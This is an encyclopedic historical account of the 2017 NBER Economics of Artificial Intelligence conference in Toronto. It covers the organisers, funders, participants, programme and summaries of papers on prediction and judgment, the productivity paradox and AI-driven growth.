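# The founding and first Toronto meeting of the NBER Economics of Artificial Intelligence conference, September 2017

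## How the conference came about

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held its first conference on the economics of artificial intelligence (AI) in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. The NBER is a US non-profit that runs conferences for economists and publishes their papers. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, professors at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, organised the meeting and asked leading economists to set a research agenda for the next 20 years. It led to a book in 2019 and an annual series of conferences.

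The organisers came to AI through a programme for start-ups at their own business school, an unusual route for economists. Their link to the NBER came through Goldfarb, who had worked for years with a group of economists there who studied digital technology. The foundation that financed that group also helped to pay for the Toronto meeting.

### The NBER and the Creative Destruction Lab

The NBER's stated object is to present economic facts and their interpretation "without policy recommendations". *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2019), the book of the Toronto meeting, includes the full rule in its opening pages. Before the NBER publishes a conference book, its president must notify every member of the board, and the directors then have 45 days to object that the manuscript recommends a policy. Universities such as Chicago, Yale and Michigan appoint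 some directors, and others come from outside organisations such as the American Economic Association and the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation. The procedure covers only manuscripts, so people could discuss policy in Toronto, where the programme included a panel on policy making.

The NBER's name lends a meeting some reputation for neutrality. The NBER also has a book series with the University of Chicago Press and many affiliated economists to draw on. Its programme, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists an NBER affiliation for 19 of the 25 people who wrote papers for the meeting. The online version shows some of them in posts they took up later, so the 2017 count may have differed slightly. All three organisers were also affiliates.

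Agrawal founded the Creative Destruction Lab (CDL) at the Rotman School in 2012 to improve Canada's weak record of turning science into companies, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper that interviewed him. According to his description in Rotman Management (2018), the school's magazine, a new group of start-ups enters each autumn, most of them with a working prototype or a proof of concept. The most common founder is a recent PhD in engineering or computer science who has spent several years on one problem. The lab does not guarantee the start-ups financing, but entrepreneurs, business leaders and investors spend a day there every eight weeks to mentor them. The lab originally aimed for its start-ups to reach $50 million in equity value within five years. Agrawal told Business Standard that after seven years the figure had passed $4.5 billion.

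### Start-ups and a business conference

The lab encountered AI in its first year, when Abe Heifets, who had a Toronto PhD in computer science and biology, brought in Chematria (now Atomwise), a company that applied a new AI technique to drug discovery. While the lab was working with him, a team of Toronto graduate students won ImageNet, a competition in which computers identify the objects in pictures. The students used deep learning, a branch of machine learning. In machine learning, computers learn from data to fill in missing information. The students won by so much that every finalist used their technique the following year.

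Agrawal gave this account in an interview that the University of Toronto republished as *'We will have raised Canada’s game'*. He said the two episodes helped persuade the lab that AI was a general purpose technology, meaning one that is used across many sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The lab therefore opened a separate stream for AI companies. Critics told him that this was too narrow, that there were too few AI start-ups to fill it and that investors were not interested. The lab had taken 25 companies in 2012, and by the time of the interview it was taking 100 in AI alone. Dated records of what the lab did next fit his sequence of events, though founders tend to tidy their accounts of successful bets in hindsight.

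It answered the critics with an annual conference, "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence", which Agrawal launched in 2015 to teach Canadian business people about the field. He co-chaired it with Shivon Zilis, a partner at the investment firm Bloomberg Beta who had written an influential survey of machine learning companies.

More than 20 people spoke at the first one, on 15 December 2015, and it sold out. The University of Toronto's *Machine learning and the market for intelligence* describes the day. Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto laboratory had made major breakthroughs in deep learning and who also worked for Google, lectured on artificial neural networks. Nick Bostrom of Oxford compared the arrival of successful AI to the rise of Homo sapiens. Steve Mann, the lab's chief scientist and a pioneer of wearable computers, read from a book by another speaker, John Markoff of *The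 New York Times*, about the tension between machines that augment people and machines that replace them. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford made the most economic argument. He wrote in a handout that Marx had not foreseen capital substituting for minds as well as muscle, and that the wealthy might end up needing few people, if any, to work for them.

Agrawal's welcome was more cautious. He said nobody could be certain whether this was the brink of a revolution or a short break in the "AI winter", the field's long spell out of favour. He expected economic turbulence because processing power, storage and sensors were getting cheaper, phones and other devices were collecting more data, and algorithms were improving. The entrepreneurs on the programme would be talking about small, specific markets, and he urged the audience not to "lose sight of the potential of a much bigger effect" across the economy.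 He also granted that the advances so far had not transformed the economy. Whether they would is close to the question the NBER meeting took up 21 months later, but little economics was available in 2015 to answer it. The university's account names only one economist among the speakers, Agrawal himself.

The second conference, on 27 October 2016, had a stronger scientific panel. According to the Creative Destruction Lab, the investor Steve Jurvetson moderated a discussion between Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* (Zhang, 2016) contains notes on the discussion taken for the technology site Synced. Much of the discussion was about what machines could not yet do. Bengio said that current models "cheat" by relying on surface regularities in their data. Sutton complained that they learned from a prepared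 training set and then stopped, whereas a child or an animal keeps learning from ordinary experience. When Jurvetson asked for a timeline for conversational machines, Bengio joked that serious scientists do not give one.

Hinton was bolder, repeating his joke about telling students not to become radiologists because deep learning would take the jobs within five years. He said deep learning would help with any prediction problem with plenty of data. Agrawal spoke at the same conference on the economics of AI, according to the page *Machine Learning & The Market for Intelligence Conference* on his website. Hinton and Salakhutdinov returned to speak at the NBER's dinner the following September.

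### Cheap prediction

On 17 November 2016, three weeks after that panel, the *Harvard Business Review* website published *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, an article by the organisers, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016). It opens with a comparison to 1995, when internet enthusiasts were announcing a "New Economy". The three wrote that economists had mostly kept their old tools and asked what was getting cheaper. Search and communication were, and people did more of both. They argued that AI makes prediction cheaper, and by prediction they mean using information one has to produce information one lacks.

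When the price of an input falls, whatever already depends on it gets cheaper, which in this case includes inventory management and demand forecasting. People also start to use the input where they never did before. The article's precedent is the semiconductor, which made arithmetic cheap. Accountants benefited at once, and photography eventually changed from a chemistry problem into an arithmetic problem. Driving was similarly becoming a prediction problem. Programmers could not write enough if-then rules to get a car through a city street, so engineers recorded people driving over millions of miles and trained the machine to predict what a human driver would do.

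The last consequence is a change in the value of the inputs that people use alongside prediction. Cheap digital arithmetic raised the value of camera hardware and lowered that of film chemicals. The article divides any activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome, where judgment means working out how much each possible outcome is worth to the person deciding. A doctor uses prediction to forecast the results of two treatments, and judgment to weigh those results against the patient's age, family and lifestyle. The article argues that as machines take over the forecasting, people will have more decisions to weigh, so human judgment will become more valuable even as human skill at prediction becomes less so.

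Readers of Gans's blog, where he also posted the article, questioned this step. One asked why a machine that can predict what a driver would do could not also predict what people would decide on an ethical question, and simply adopt that decision. Another argued, in economists' terms, that judgment is a complement to prediction when the machine predicts the state of the world, but a substitute when it predicts the person's own action. The article partly concedes the point by accepting that some judgment tasks will turn into series of predictions. Its optimistic conclusion about human work therefore depends on how many do, but it offers no evidence about that.

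Seven weeks later, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb presented a more careful version of their argument to economists, in a two-hour session that Goldfarb chaired at the American Economic Association's meeting in Chicago on 6 January 2017. The session's abstracts are in the association's *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The three now held that better prediction raises the return to some types of judgment and lowers the return to others, "hence, not all human judgment will be a complement to AI". They also considered what happens when machines learn to predict human judgment, which the blog readers had asked about.

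The other two papers dealt with the economy as a whole. William Nordhaus of Yale tested the idea of an economic "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI would reinforce one another and growth would rise sharply. The outcome in his model depends on how easily information can replace conventional inputs. His tests suggested that the singularity was not near.

Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Pascual Restrepo treated production as a set of tasks. In their model, automation moves tasks from workers to machines and tends to reduce both employment and labour's share of income, while the invention of new, more complex tasks, in which people have the advantage, tends to raise them. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, wages fall relative to the cost of capital, which makes further automation less attractive and new labour-intensive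 tasks more attractive. Under reasonable conditions, the economy then returns towards its earlier balance. That balance may still be a poor one, because firms have a reason to automate too much to the extent that workers earn more than the minimum it would take to employ them. Inequality also rises during the transitions.

Benjamin Jones, Erik Brynjolfsson and Orie Shelef commented on the three papers. Jones and Brynjolfsson each later presented a paper in Toronto. Goldfarb's curriculum vitae lists talks on the prediction paper at MIT in April 2017, at a marketing conference in June and at the NBER's summer meeting on digitization in July (Goldfarb 2022).

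A week after the Toronto meeting, Gans posted the recordings on his blog, Digitopoly, under the title *Videos from the Economics of AI Conference*. He called the meeting the first "fully fledged" conference on the subject. He did not explain the qualifier, but judging by the earlier events, it is fair. The lab's conferences covered the economic effects of AI for a business audience, and scientists and investors did much of the talking. The Chicago session presented economic research, but it had only three papers in one afternoon slot of a much larger meeting. The Toronto meeting lasted two full days and had 14 papers, each followed by comments from its own discussant, another scholar.

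### The backers

The *Introduction* to the 2019 volume, by the organisers Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, names four supporters: the NBER's digitization initiative, the Sloan Foundation, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and the Creative Destruction Lab. According to the volume's acknowledgments, Sloan, CIFAR and the lab provided the money, while the digitization initiative, under Shane Greenstein, was "a key early supporter".

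Sloan, a US philanthropic foundation, had financed Greenstein's group from the start. It gave the NBER a first grant of $999,155 for research on the economics of digital information (Sloan Foundation, 2010) and a further $667,316 for three more years (Sloan Foundation, 2014). The Toronto organisers also had connections to the group. Greenstein had sat on Goldfarb's dissertation committee at Northwestern University and had written papers with him since the early 2000s, and Goldfarb had helped to organise the group's conference and book in 2012 and 2013. Gans recalled in Digitopoly's *Grant from the Sloan Foundation* (2011) that his blog had started because of the same programme. The post announced that Sloan had just given $976,000 to a project on the economics of knowledge that he was to run with Fiona Murray of MIT.

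Sloan gave the Toronto meeting advice as well as money. The acknowledgments credit Danny Goroff of the foundation with guidance that improved the agenda, and thank James Poterba, the NBER's president, for allowing the organisers flexibility. They credit CIFAR only with funding. The lab already knew CIFAR, having given it an award at the December 2015 conference.

The record does not show how much any of the three funders paid. The Sloan Foundation (2017) lists $724,000 awarded to the NBER that year to support Greenstein's digitization group for three more years, but nothing links a particular part of that sum to the Toronto meeting. Sloan made its grant for a series of AI conferences a year later (Sloan Foundation 2018). The foundation later wrote that it had helped launch the NBER's working group on AI in 2017, when "only scattered researchers" were studying the subject (Sloan Foundation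 2023).

The record does not show who first proposed the meeting, and none of the people involved has published an account that settles the question. Given the history between Goldfarb and Greenstein, the idea may well have reached the NBER through them.

### The organisers' interests

All three organisers held posts at one of the three funders, a lab that Agrawal had founded. Goldfarb had been its Chief Data Scientist since 2015, and Gans was its chief economist by the time of Agrawal's interview, published a few months after the meeting. In disclosures published by the NBER, Agrawal and Gans state that they receive compensation from the lab. Goldfarb lists his post at the lab without mentioning pay, and states that he has no direct conflicts of interest.

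In the same disclosures, Agrawal and Goldfarb report holding shares in technology companies as part of broader portfolios, and Gans reports that he has equity in or advises a number of start-ups. Agrawal and Gans also report royalties from *Prediction Machines*, the 2018 book in which the three organisers expanded their argument that AI makes prediction cheaper. Goldfarb runs a consulting company that advises on AI strategy and whose clients have included Meta and the US Federal Trade Commission. Agrawal also discloses on his website that he co-founded the company Sanctuary AI.

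People with these interests had reason to want economists to take AI seriously, which is relevant to the organisers' claims about how much the technology will matter. However, the disclosures were made long after the meeting. Agrawal's is dated 29 April 2025 and does not establish what the lab was paying anyone in September 2017.

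## The invitation, the format and the people

The organisers held the Toronto meeting because AI was improving quickly and few economists had studied it. In the introduction to the 2019 volume, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that AI might affect productivity, growth, inequality, market power, innovation and employment, and that the White House had published several reports on this in 2016. The little research economists had produced drew on older technologies such as factory robots, which "capture only part of the economic reach of AI". Economists can use data on robots to study what happens to workers in a car plant, but can learn little from it about a university that uses an algorithm to choose its students. The organisers argued that nobody could design policy to prepare for the changes without better research. They expected the meeting only to set the agenda for that research.

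### The comparison with 1995

The organisers asked invitees to imagine 1995, when the internet was about to transform whole industries, and consider what would have happened to research on the internet if the leading economists had met then to plan it. They wrote that economists now had the same opportunity with AI, so they were bringing together "30 leading economists" to plan the next 20 years of research.

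The exact wording of the invitation is uncertain. In an earlier draft of the introduction, Agrawal and colleagues quoted it as promising "a group of leading economists", with no number, and describing the internet as "about to become a thing". They may have sent more than one version, or edited the text for publication.

The year before, the organisers had drawn a different lesson from 1995, which was that economists' existing tools had worked well for the internet. Agrawal made this point at the Creative Destruction Lab's October 2016 conference, as Vanian (2016) reported for *Fortune* in *How Economists View the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, and the article that Gans published with Agrawal and Goldfarb opened with it. If the tools did work well, it is not obvious what a meeting in 1995 would have added. The invitation mentions no mistake that economists made about the internet and no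 finding that came too late.

The two positions are compatible, because economists can have a sound theory and still lack evidence. In 1995 they could predict that cheaper search would lead to more searching, but they could not tell from this whose wages would rise. The organisers' introduction contains an example, although they do not use it to make this point. They cite a study of broadband and workers' skills as part of their evidence that computers and the internet probably increased inequality, and that study was published in 2015, 20 years after the date in the invitation.

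The best argument for starting early is the need for data. According to the introduction, with the existing measures of AI "we may never get answers". In a chapter quoted there, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans found no public data on how widely firms had adopted it. Economists who agree early on what they need to know can press for surveys while the technology is still spreading, which matters because those years are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Planning 20 years ahead is riskier. A group that met in 1995 would have drawn up its agenda before Google or Facebook existed and had to guess at much of what later mattered.

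### Unfinished work

The organisers asked each scholar who accepted to write up and present ideas on a specific topic within their expertise. Some titles on the programme, such as "Trade", "Privacy" and "Market Design", look more like assigned topics than titles of papers. Most papers had 45 minutes, including the discussant's comments.

Economists usually bring papers with results to a conference, and a discussant looks for weaknesses in them. In Toronto the organisers wanted people to concentrate on the work that remained to be done, and they welcomed "informed speculation". The published introduction calls the conference "unique" for this, while the draft said only that they found it "exciting". They also wanted participants to debate which questions mattered most. Someone at the meeting called algorithmic collusion, in which firms' pricing software keeps prices high, "economist catnip",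 meaning that it was fun to think about but unlikely to be among the most important questions.

Papers prepared for the meeting could be unfinished, as *Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics* (Camerer, 2017) shows. Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), dated his draft 7 September, six days before the meeting began. He offered two and a half ideas, the half being a short one, and called them highly speculative. He apologised for not being an expert on AI and for having written in a hurry. Two sentences end in blanks left for examples, and a footnote is a reminder to add a paper. But the draft also describes completed experiments on bargaining and on choices between gambles, so he was speculating from existing evidence.

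Other papers were more conventional. David Autor of MIT and Anna Salomons of Utrecht University had analysed productivity and employment in 19 countries over more than 35 years. By contrast, the NBER's published summary of the meeting has no abstract for six of the 14 papers.

### The two days

The meeting took place in the Willard Room, which is in the InterContinental Hotel on Bloor Street, according to the NBER's programme for the following year. Participants could meet over dinner the evening before. Each day had seven papers, and most of those on jobs and incomes were on the second day.

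| Topic | Authors, with their 2017 institutions | Discussant |
|---|---|---|
| **Wednesday 13 September** | | |
| Innovation | Iain Cockburn (Boston University), Rebecca Henderson (Harvard), Scott Stern (MIT) | Matthew Mitchell |
| The productivity paradox | Erik Brynjolfsson (MIT), Daniel Rock (MIT), Chad Syverson (Chicago) | Rebecca Henderson |
| Market design | Paul Milgrom (Stanford), Steven Tadelis (Berkeley) | Matt Taddy |
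| Impact on economics | Susan Athey (Stanford) | Mara Lederman |
| Prediction and judgment | Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb (Toronto) | Andrea Prat |
| Privacy | Catherine Tucker (MIT) | Ginger Zhe Jin |
| Trade | Daniel Trefler, Avi Goldfarb (Toronto) | Dave Donaldson |
| **Thursday 14 September** | | |
| Behavioural economics | Colin Camerer (Caltech) | Daniel Kahneman |
| Income distribution | Jeffrey Sachs (Columbia) | Susan Dynarski |
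| Economic growth | Philippe Aghion (Collège de France), Benjamin Jones (Northwestern), Charles Jones (Stanford) | Patrick Francois |
| History and the long run | Joel Mokyr (Northwestern) | Manuel Trajtenberg |
| Market structure and competition | Carl Shapiro, Hal Varian (Berkeley) | Judith Chevalier |
| Worker-replacing technology and incomes | Joseph Stiglitz (Columbia), Anton Korinek (Johns Hopkins) | Tyler Cowen |
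| Productivity growth and employment | David Autor (MIT), Anna Salomons (Utrecht) | Betsey Stevenson |

The institutions in the table come from the NBER's summary, because the online programme gives later ones for some people, such as Stanford for Brynjolfsson and the University of Virginia for Korinek. Korinek and Stiglitz's slides for the Toronto meeting, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2017), confirm that Korinek was then at Johns Hopkins. Varian is listed under Berkeley in the summary and under Google on the programme. Salomons appears only in the summary, which misspells her name.

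### Who took part

The NBER's programme names 44 people. Four were guests from outside economics. The investor Vinod Khosla spoke at lunch on the first day, and three AI scientists spoke at dinner. The other 40 were authors, discussants and policy panellists, a third more than the 30 in the invitation.

Not all 40 had to attend, since a paper with three authors needs only one of them to present it. At least 30 people were there if the three organisers, everyone with their own speaking role and at least one author per paper came. The match with the invitation is probably a coincidence, because nothing suggests that the organisers counted this way. The programme does not show how many people came to listen, and Gans wrote on Digitopoly only that "it was a good crowd".

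The 40 covered most of the main fields of economics, including growth, labour, trade, competition, innovation and economic history. The main exception was Kahneman, a psychologist. Their workplaces were much less varied. According to the programme, 31 were at institutions in the United States and seven in Canada, six of them at the University of Toronto. Aghion was in Paris and Trajtenberg in Tel Aviv. Nobody came from an institution in East or South Asia, Africa or Latin America, although Goldfarb and Trefler closely examine China in their chapter on trade in the 2019 volume. Almost everyone worked at a university. The programme lists Varian at Google and Taddy at Amazon, though Taddy may have joined Amazon later. It lists nobody from a trade union or a government department.

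Some well-known contributors to the subject were also missing from the programme. Nordhaus, Acemoglu and Restrepo, who had presented papers at the Chicago session in January, were not on it. Nor was Jason Furman, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers when the White House issued its 2016 reports on AI. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Furman all later wrote chapters for the book.

Cowen (2017) posted a link to the programme on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and noted that "many luminaries were present". One of his readers complained of people "with no actual practical knowledge of a topic" meeting to discuss it. That was unfair to Varian, and to Milgrom and Tadelis, whose subject was the design of real markets. But the reader had a point about AI itself, since the three people on the programme who had done most to build the technology neither presented a paper nor commented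 on one.

Kahneman and Stiglitz already had Nobel prizes in economics. Milgrom shared the economics prize in 2020, Hinton shared the physics prize in 2024, and Mokyr and Aghion shared the 2025 economics prize with Peter Howitt. In *A Nobel for Innovation*, Bryan (2025) welcomed the 2025 economics award as a prize for research on innovation.

### Policy without recommendations

The organisers wanted research that would help governments prepare for AI, but the NBER bans policy recommendations. The rule, as Agrawal and colleagues reprint it, exempts conference commenters who are not NBER affiliates. The online programme lists no NBER affiliation for six of the 14 discussants: Mitchell, Taddy, Lederman, Kahneman, Francois and Cowen. If that was also true in 2017, they could recommend policies in their published comments. The other eight could not, and the exemption does not cover papers. Papers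 on the NBER's website must also avoid recommendations, though they do not need the board's approval.

This still leaves economists plenty of room, because they can predict a policy's effects without urging anyone to adopt it. In the abstract of their paper on innovation, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern suggest that policies that encourage sharing important datasets can increase competition and make research more productive. They word this as a forecast, but most readers would take it as advice. Furman came closer to making a recommendation in his chapter for the book, where he wrote of AI that "our first impulse should be to embrace it fully". But he was expressing an attitude there, not asking a government to do anything in particular.

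The panel on policy making filled the last hour of the first afternoon. Athey spoke alongside Austan Goolsbee of the University of Chicago, who had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Obama, and Lawrence Summers of Harvard, a former US Treasury secretary. The organisers filmed all the talks and discussions, but the 2019 volume includes no transcript of the panel. Summers did not contribute to the book, and Athey's chapter covers machine learning as a tool for economists.

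Goolsbee's chapter, "Public Policy in an AI Economy", is therefore the best guide to what any of the three thought, although he may have said something different on the day. He expected AI to raise living standards but thought it could displace many workers in the short term. Much of his argument concerns universal basic income, a regular government cash payment to everyone, which technologists were promoting as an answer to job losses.

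Goolsbee saw an advantage in separating income from work if AI had already caused high unemployment. In an economy like that of the time, however, he expected a basic income to make many low-paid people stop working. He also thought it would tend to take money from the very poor, because a fixed budget would have to cover everyone. Finally, he objected to plans to pay for it by abolishing benefits in kind, such as food and medical care. He expected that some people would waste the cash and then turn up at an emergency room, or their children would go hungry, and under the new rules they would get no more help. Goolsbee could write about policy and stay within the NBER's rule because he was assessing other people's proposal instead of making his own.

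### The investor and the scientists

Khosla, who runs the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, spoke during lunch on the first day. The programme gives no title for his talk, but it was probably "AI: Musings of a Technology Optimist", about the large structural changes that AI would bring to many industries. An undated page on his firm's website, *Economics of AI Workshop*, describes a talk with that title.

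The dinner panelists that evening were Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. Each held a university post and also worked in industry, Hinton at Google, LeCun at Facebook and Salakhutdinov at Apple. Hinton and LeCun later shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). According to the organisers, the three gave the economists useful detail about what AI could do and what it was likely to do next.

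Two discussants recorded some of what the scientists said. Kahneman, who admitted the next morning that he had not understood most of the first day, disagreed with one scientist's remark that people would always prefer emotional contact with other people. A rough transcript posted that month by Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, under the title *Must-Watch*, has question marks in place of the speaker's name, but the edited text, Kahneman (2019), *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, identifies the speaker as LeCun.

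Francois, an economist at the University of British Columbia, wrote in his published comment that many discussions at the meeting had centred on whether machines might one day do everything better than people, and that he found the scientists' views on this "compelling". He then considered a world in which machines are better at every task, which suggests that the scientists thought it possible. LeCun's remark is consistent with this, since people might prefer a human carer even to a more capable machine. Kahneman also noticed how often participants asked, in the talks and in conversation, whether anything would remain that only people could do.

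## How the meeting defined AI and what its papers argued

Economists at the Toronto meeting used "AI" to mean three things. In the introduction to the 2019 volume, Agrawal and colleagues started from the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines AI as computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. They called this definition "broad and fluid". Winning at chess counted as AI until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and after that people called it computer science.

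Most of the book's chapters use AI to mean machine learning. Several also touch on artificial general intelligence, a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence in every area. None makes it the main subject, but the organisers thought its economic effects were worth studying, whether it arrived soon, in a thousand years or never. Other chapters are about automation, which the organisers saw as a possible result of AI rather than as AI itself. Much of the evidence concerns automation because the available data were mostly on factory robots.

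Some disagreements at the meeting came partly from these different meanings of AI. The organisers argued that people would still be needed for judgment, but they were referring to machine learning as it stood in 2017. Daniel Kahneman rejected their argument and asked his audience to imagine the technology in 50 years.

### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the organisers' own paper (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2019), examined how much a better prediction is worth to the person who has to act on it. It dropped economists' usual assumption that people know how much they would gain or lose from each action in each situation.

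A made-up example shows why this matters. A woman can stay in her present job, which is worth 4 to her, or take one abroad that is equally likely to be hectic or quiet. One of the two would suit her and be worth 10, and the other would make her miserable and be worth −6. If she has to choose without knowing which it will be, the job abroad is worth 2 on average, so she stays. If a machine can predict with certainty which it will be, she goes if the job would suit her and stays if it would not. That gives her 7 on average (half of 10 plus half of 4) instead of 4, so the prediction is worth 3.

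But the prediction helps her only if she knows which kind of job she likes. If she doesn't, even a perfect prediction that the new job is hectic leaves her no better off. Taking the job is still a gamble worth 2, so she stays.

In the paper, judgment is the process of working it out, which takes time. In each period the person has some chance of reaching an answer, and delay reduces the value of whatever she then chooses. If delay reduces the value by more than three-sevenths in this example, the 7 falls below 4 and she does better to stay put without thinking about it.

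Prediction also saves effort, because she needs to think only about the kind of job she will actually get. The organisers therefore found that prediction and judgment are usually complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. In their conclusion they add that judgment must not be "too difficult", because then nobody would bother with it. Their proof also shows that improving judgment makes prediction less valuable if judgment is already so quick that people would think through every possibility anyway.

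In *Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) assumed that only humans can exercise judgment, so their model does not show that judgment will stay human. They stated this assumption in a footnote that was already in the draft for the meeting. Their reason was that, outside some rudimentary experiments, AI had no way to find out what people value.

They were also less sure than many economists that people would keep the complex work. They speculated that machines would handle the most common situations, because people know the right response and can program it. Machines might also handle the rarest situations, where nobody knows a better response than a standard default. People would then handle the cases in between.

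*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2018), a set of workshop slides from five months after the meeting, was more specific about which kind of judgment would gain value. In its radiology example, the safe action is an invasive procedure to identify a mass and the risky one is to wait. Better scans let doctors wait more often. Skill at spotting patients for whom waiting has a hidden downside then becomes more valuable, while skill at finding hidden reasons to take a risk becomes less so.

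Andrea Prat of Columbia University, the discussant, welcomed the change of assumption. In Prat (2019), *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, he used the example of university admissions. An algorithm trained on past students can forecast an applicant's grades fairly well, but the university does not know how much admitting people with high grades will affect its reputation and finances decades later. Prat did not think AI could determine this.

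He also noted that the model does not account for applicants and fraudsters changing their behaviour once they learn how an algorithm assesses them. The data used to train the algorithm then no longer describe the people it has to assess. Prediction may therefore not stay as cheap or as accurate as the organisers' argument suggests where people have a reason to game the algorithm.

### The productivity paradox

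AI should eventually raise productivity if it matters as much as the organisers expected, but there was little sign of this in 2017. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, reported that US output per hour of work grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which they had data. Meanwhile, the best programs' error rate in labelling ImageNet photographs fell from over 30% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2017, compared with about 5% for people.

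They considered four explanations:

- **False hopes.** AI might simply disappoint, as nuclear power did when it never became "too cheap to meter". They thought it too early to conclude this.
- **Mismeasurement.** Statistics miss much of the benefit of free apps and social networks. But they missed benefits in earlier periods too, and several studies had found that this could not explain most of the slowdown.
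- **Concentrated gains.** A few firms might be capturing the benefits while others wasted effort trying to take them away. Two of the most profitable uses of AI were online advertising and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The authors doubted that the waste was large enough to cancel out the gains.
- **Lags.** The technology might be as good as it looked, but firms would need years to reorganise around it.

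In their draft for the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) already favoured lags as the explanation, because AI looked like a general purpose technology and earlier ones had been slow to raise productivity. At least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, about 30 years after the shift to the type of alternating current they later used. Factory owners at first used electricity only to save on power. The larger gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory floor and run assembly lines. Earlier research by Brynjolfsson had similarly found that the benefits of firms' computer spending peaked after about seven years.

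Official statistics can make the wait look worse. If a firm moves ten of its hundred workers from serving customers to preparing data for a machine learning system, statisticians see the same hundred people producing less, because they do not count the data and know-how as output, even though these have lasting value. Productivity looks too low while firms are building these assets, and can look too high later when they use them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit Lawrence Summers, who sat on the meeting's policy panel, with comparing this to a J-curve, a line that dips before it rises.

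The case for lags is plausible but hard to test, because a technology with delayed benefits at first looks much like one that will never have any. The paper showed that productivity growth in one decade barely helps predict growth in the next. This weakens pessimistic forecasts that extrapolate from the slowdown, but it is not evidence that AI will end it. The paper also estimated that if self-driving vehicles cut the number of US drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million over ten years, productivity growth would rise by 0.17 percentage points a year. At that rate, restoring the growth of 1995 to 2004 would take about nine such technologies, or fewer if the indirect effects were large, as its authors expected.

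Rebecca Henderson, the discussant, agreed about lags and was pleased to see economists take organisational culture seriously. When she submitted a paper on a similar theme 25 years earlier, an editor told her she might as well have suggested the moon was made of green cheese. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox"*, Henderson (2019) objected that the paper covered the cost of change to firms but not enough of the cost to society. A strategy chief at a large accounting firm had told her that the firm planned to hire 75% fewer graduates within four to five years, largely because AI could do much of the auditing.

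Henderson was worried about the graduates such firms would not hire and the millions of drivers who might lose their jobs. She thought helping them would take investment, perhaps in education and relocation, and saw a real risk that without it a public backlash would slow the spread of AI. Her evidence on accounting was one conversation, but her point matters because it implies that the length of the lag depends partly on politics.

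Nine years later, the paradox is still not fully resolved. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) call the effect of generative AI on labour productivity uncertain. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by one of Rock's co-authors, Rock thinks the machine learning of the 2010s is probably showing up in the statistics by now, but generative AI is still too new to do so. The mismeasurement explanation also has new supporters. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argued in 2025 that national accounts may miss gains in quality and time saved, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026).

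Baily and colleagues take up a question from another Toronto paper, in which Cockburn, Henderson and Stern proposed that deep learning might be a new "method of invention", a tool that makes research itself more productive. Such a tool would matter for growth because most inventions raise productivity once, as people adopt them, whereas a better way of inventing can keep raising it. According to the NBER's summary of the meeting, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern also found that AI research had shifted strongly towards applied work on learning systems after 2009.

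### Growth and the tasks that are hard to improve

But faster invention does not guarantee faster growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) started from the economist William Baumol's observation that when one sector becomes much more productive, its products get cheap and its share of the economy often shrinks, as happened to farming. People then spend more of their money on whatever has not improved. The paper concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

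Their model treats output as a combination of many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. In a simple form it is:

Y = A × [b × M^ρ + (1 − b) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, and b is the share of tasks that machines do. M is how much machines produce of each automated task, and H is how much people produce of each of the others. ρ measures how well one task can replace another. The argument applies when ρ is negative, which means that plenty of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another.

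Suppose A is 1, machines do half the tasks and ρ is −1. If M and H are both 1, output is 1. If machines then become 100 times as productive, output rises only to 1.98, and further improvements in machines can never raise it above 2, because the tasks humans do limit it. In competitive markets, the automated tasks' share of income would also fall from 50% to about 1%.

If machines instead did 90% of the tasks and everyone moved to the remaining 10%, each of those tasks would get five times as much labour and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 50. In this model, the number of tasks left to people therefore matters more than how well machines do the tasks they already have. Automating everything would remove the human bottleneck, but the paper argued that something else essential might still be hard to improve, even for machines that could improve themselves. It also argued that AI could slow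 growth if it made inventions easier to copy, because firms would then have less reason to invent.

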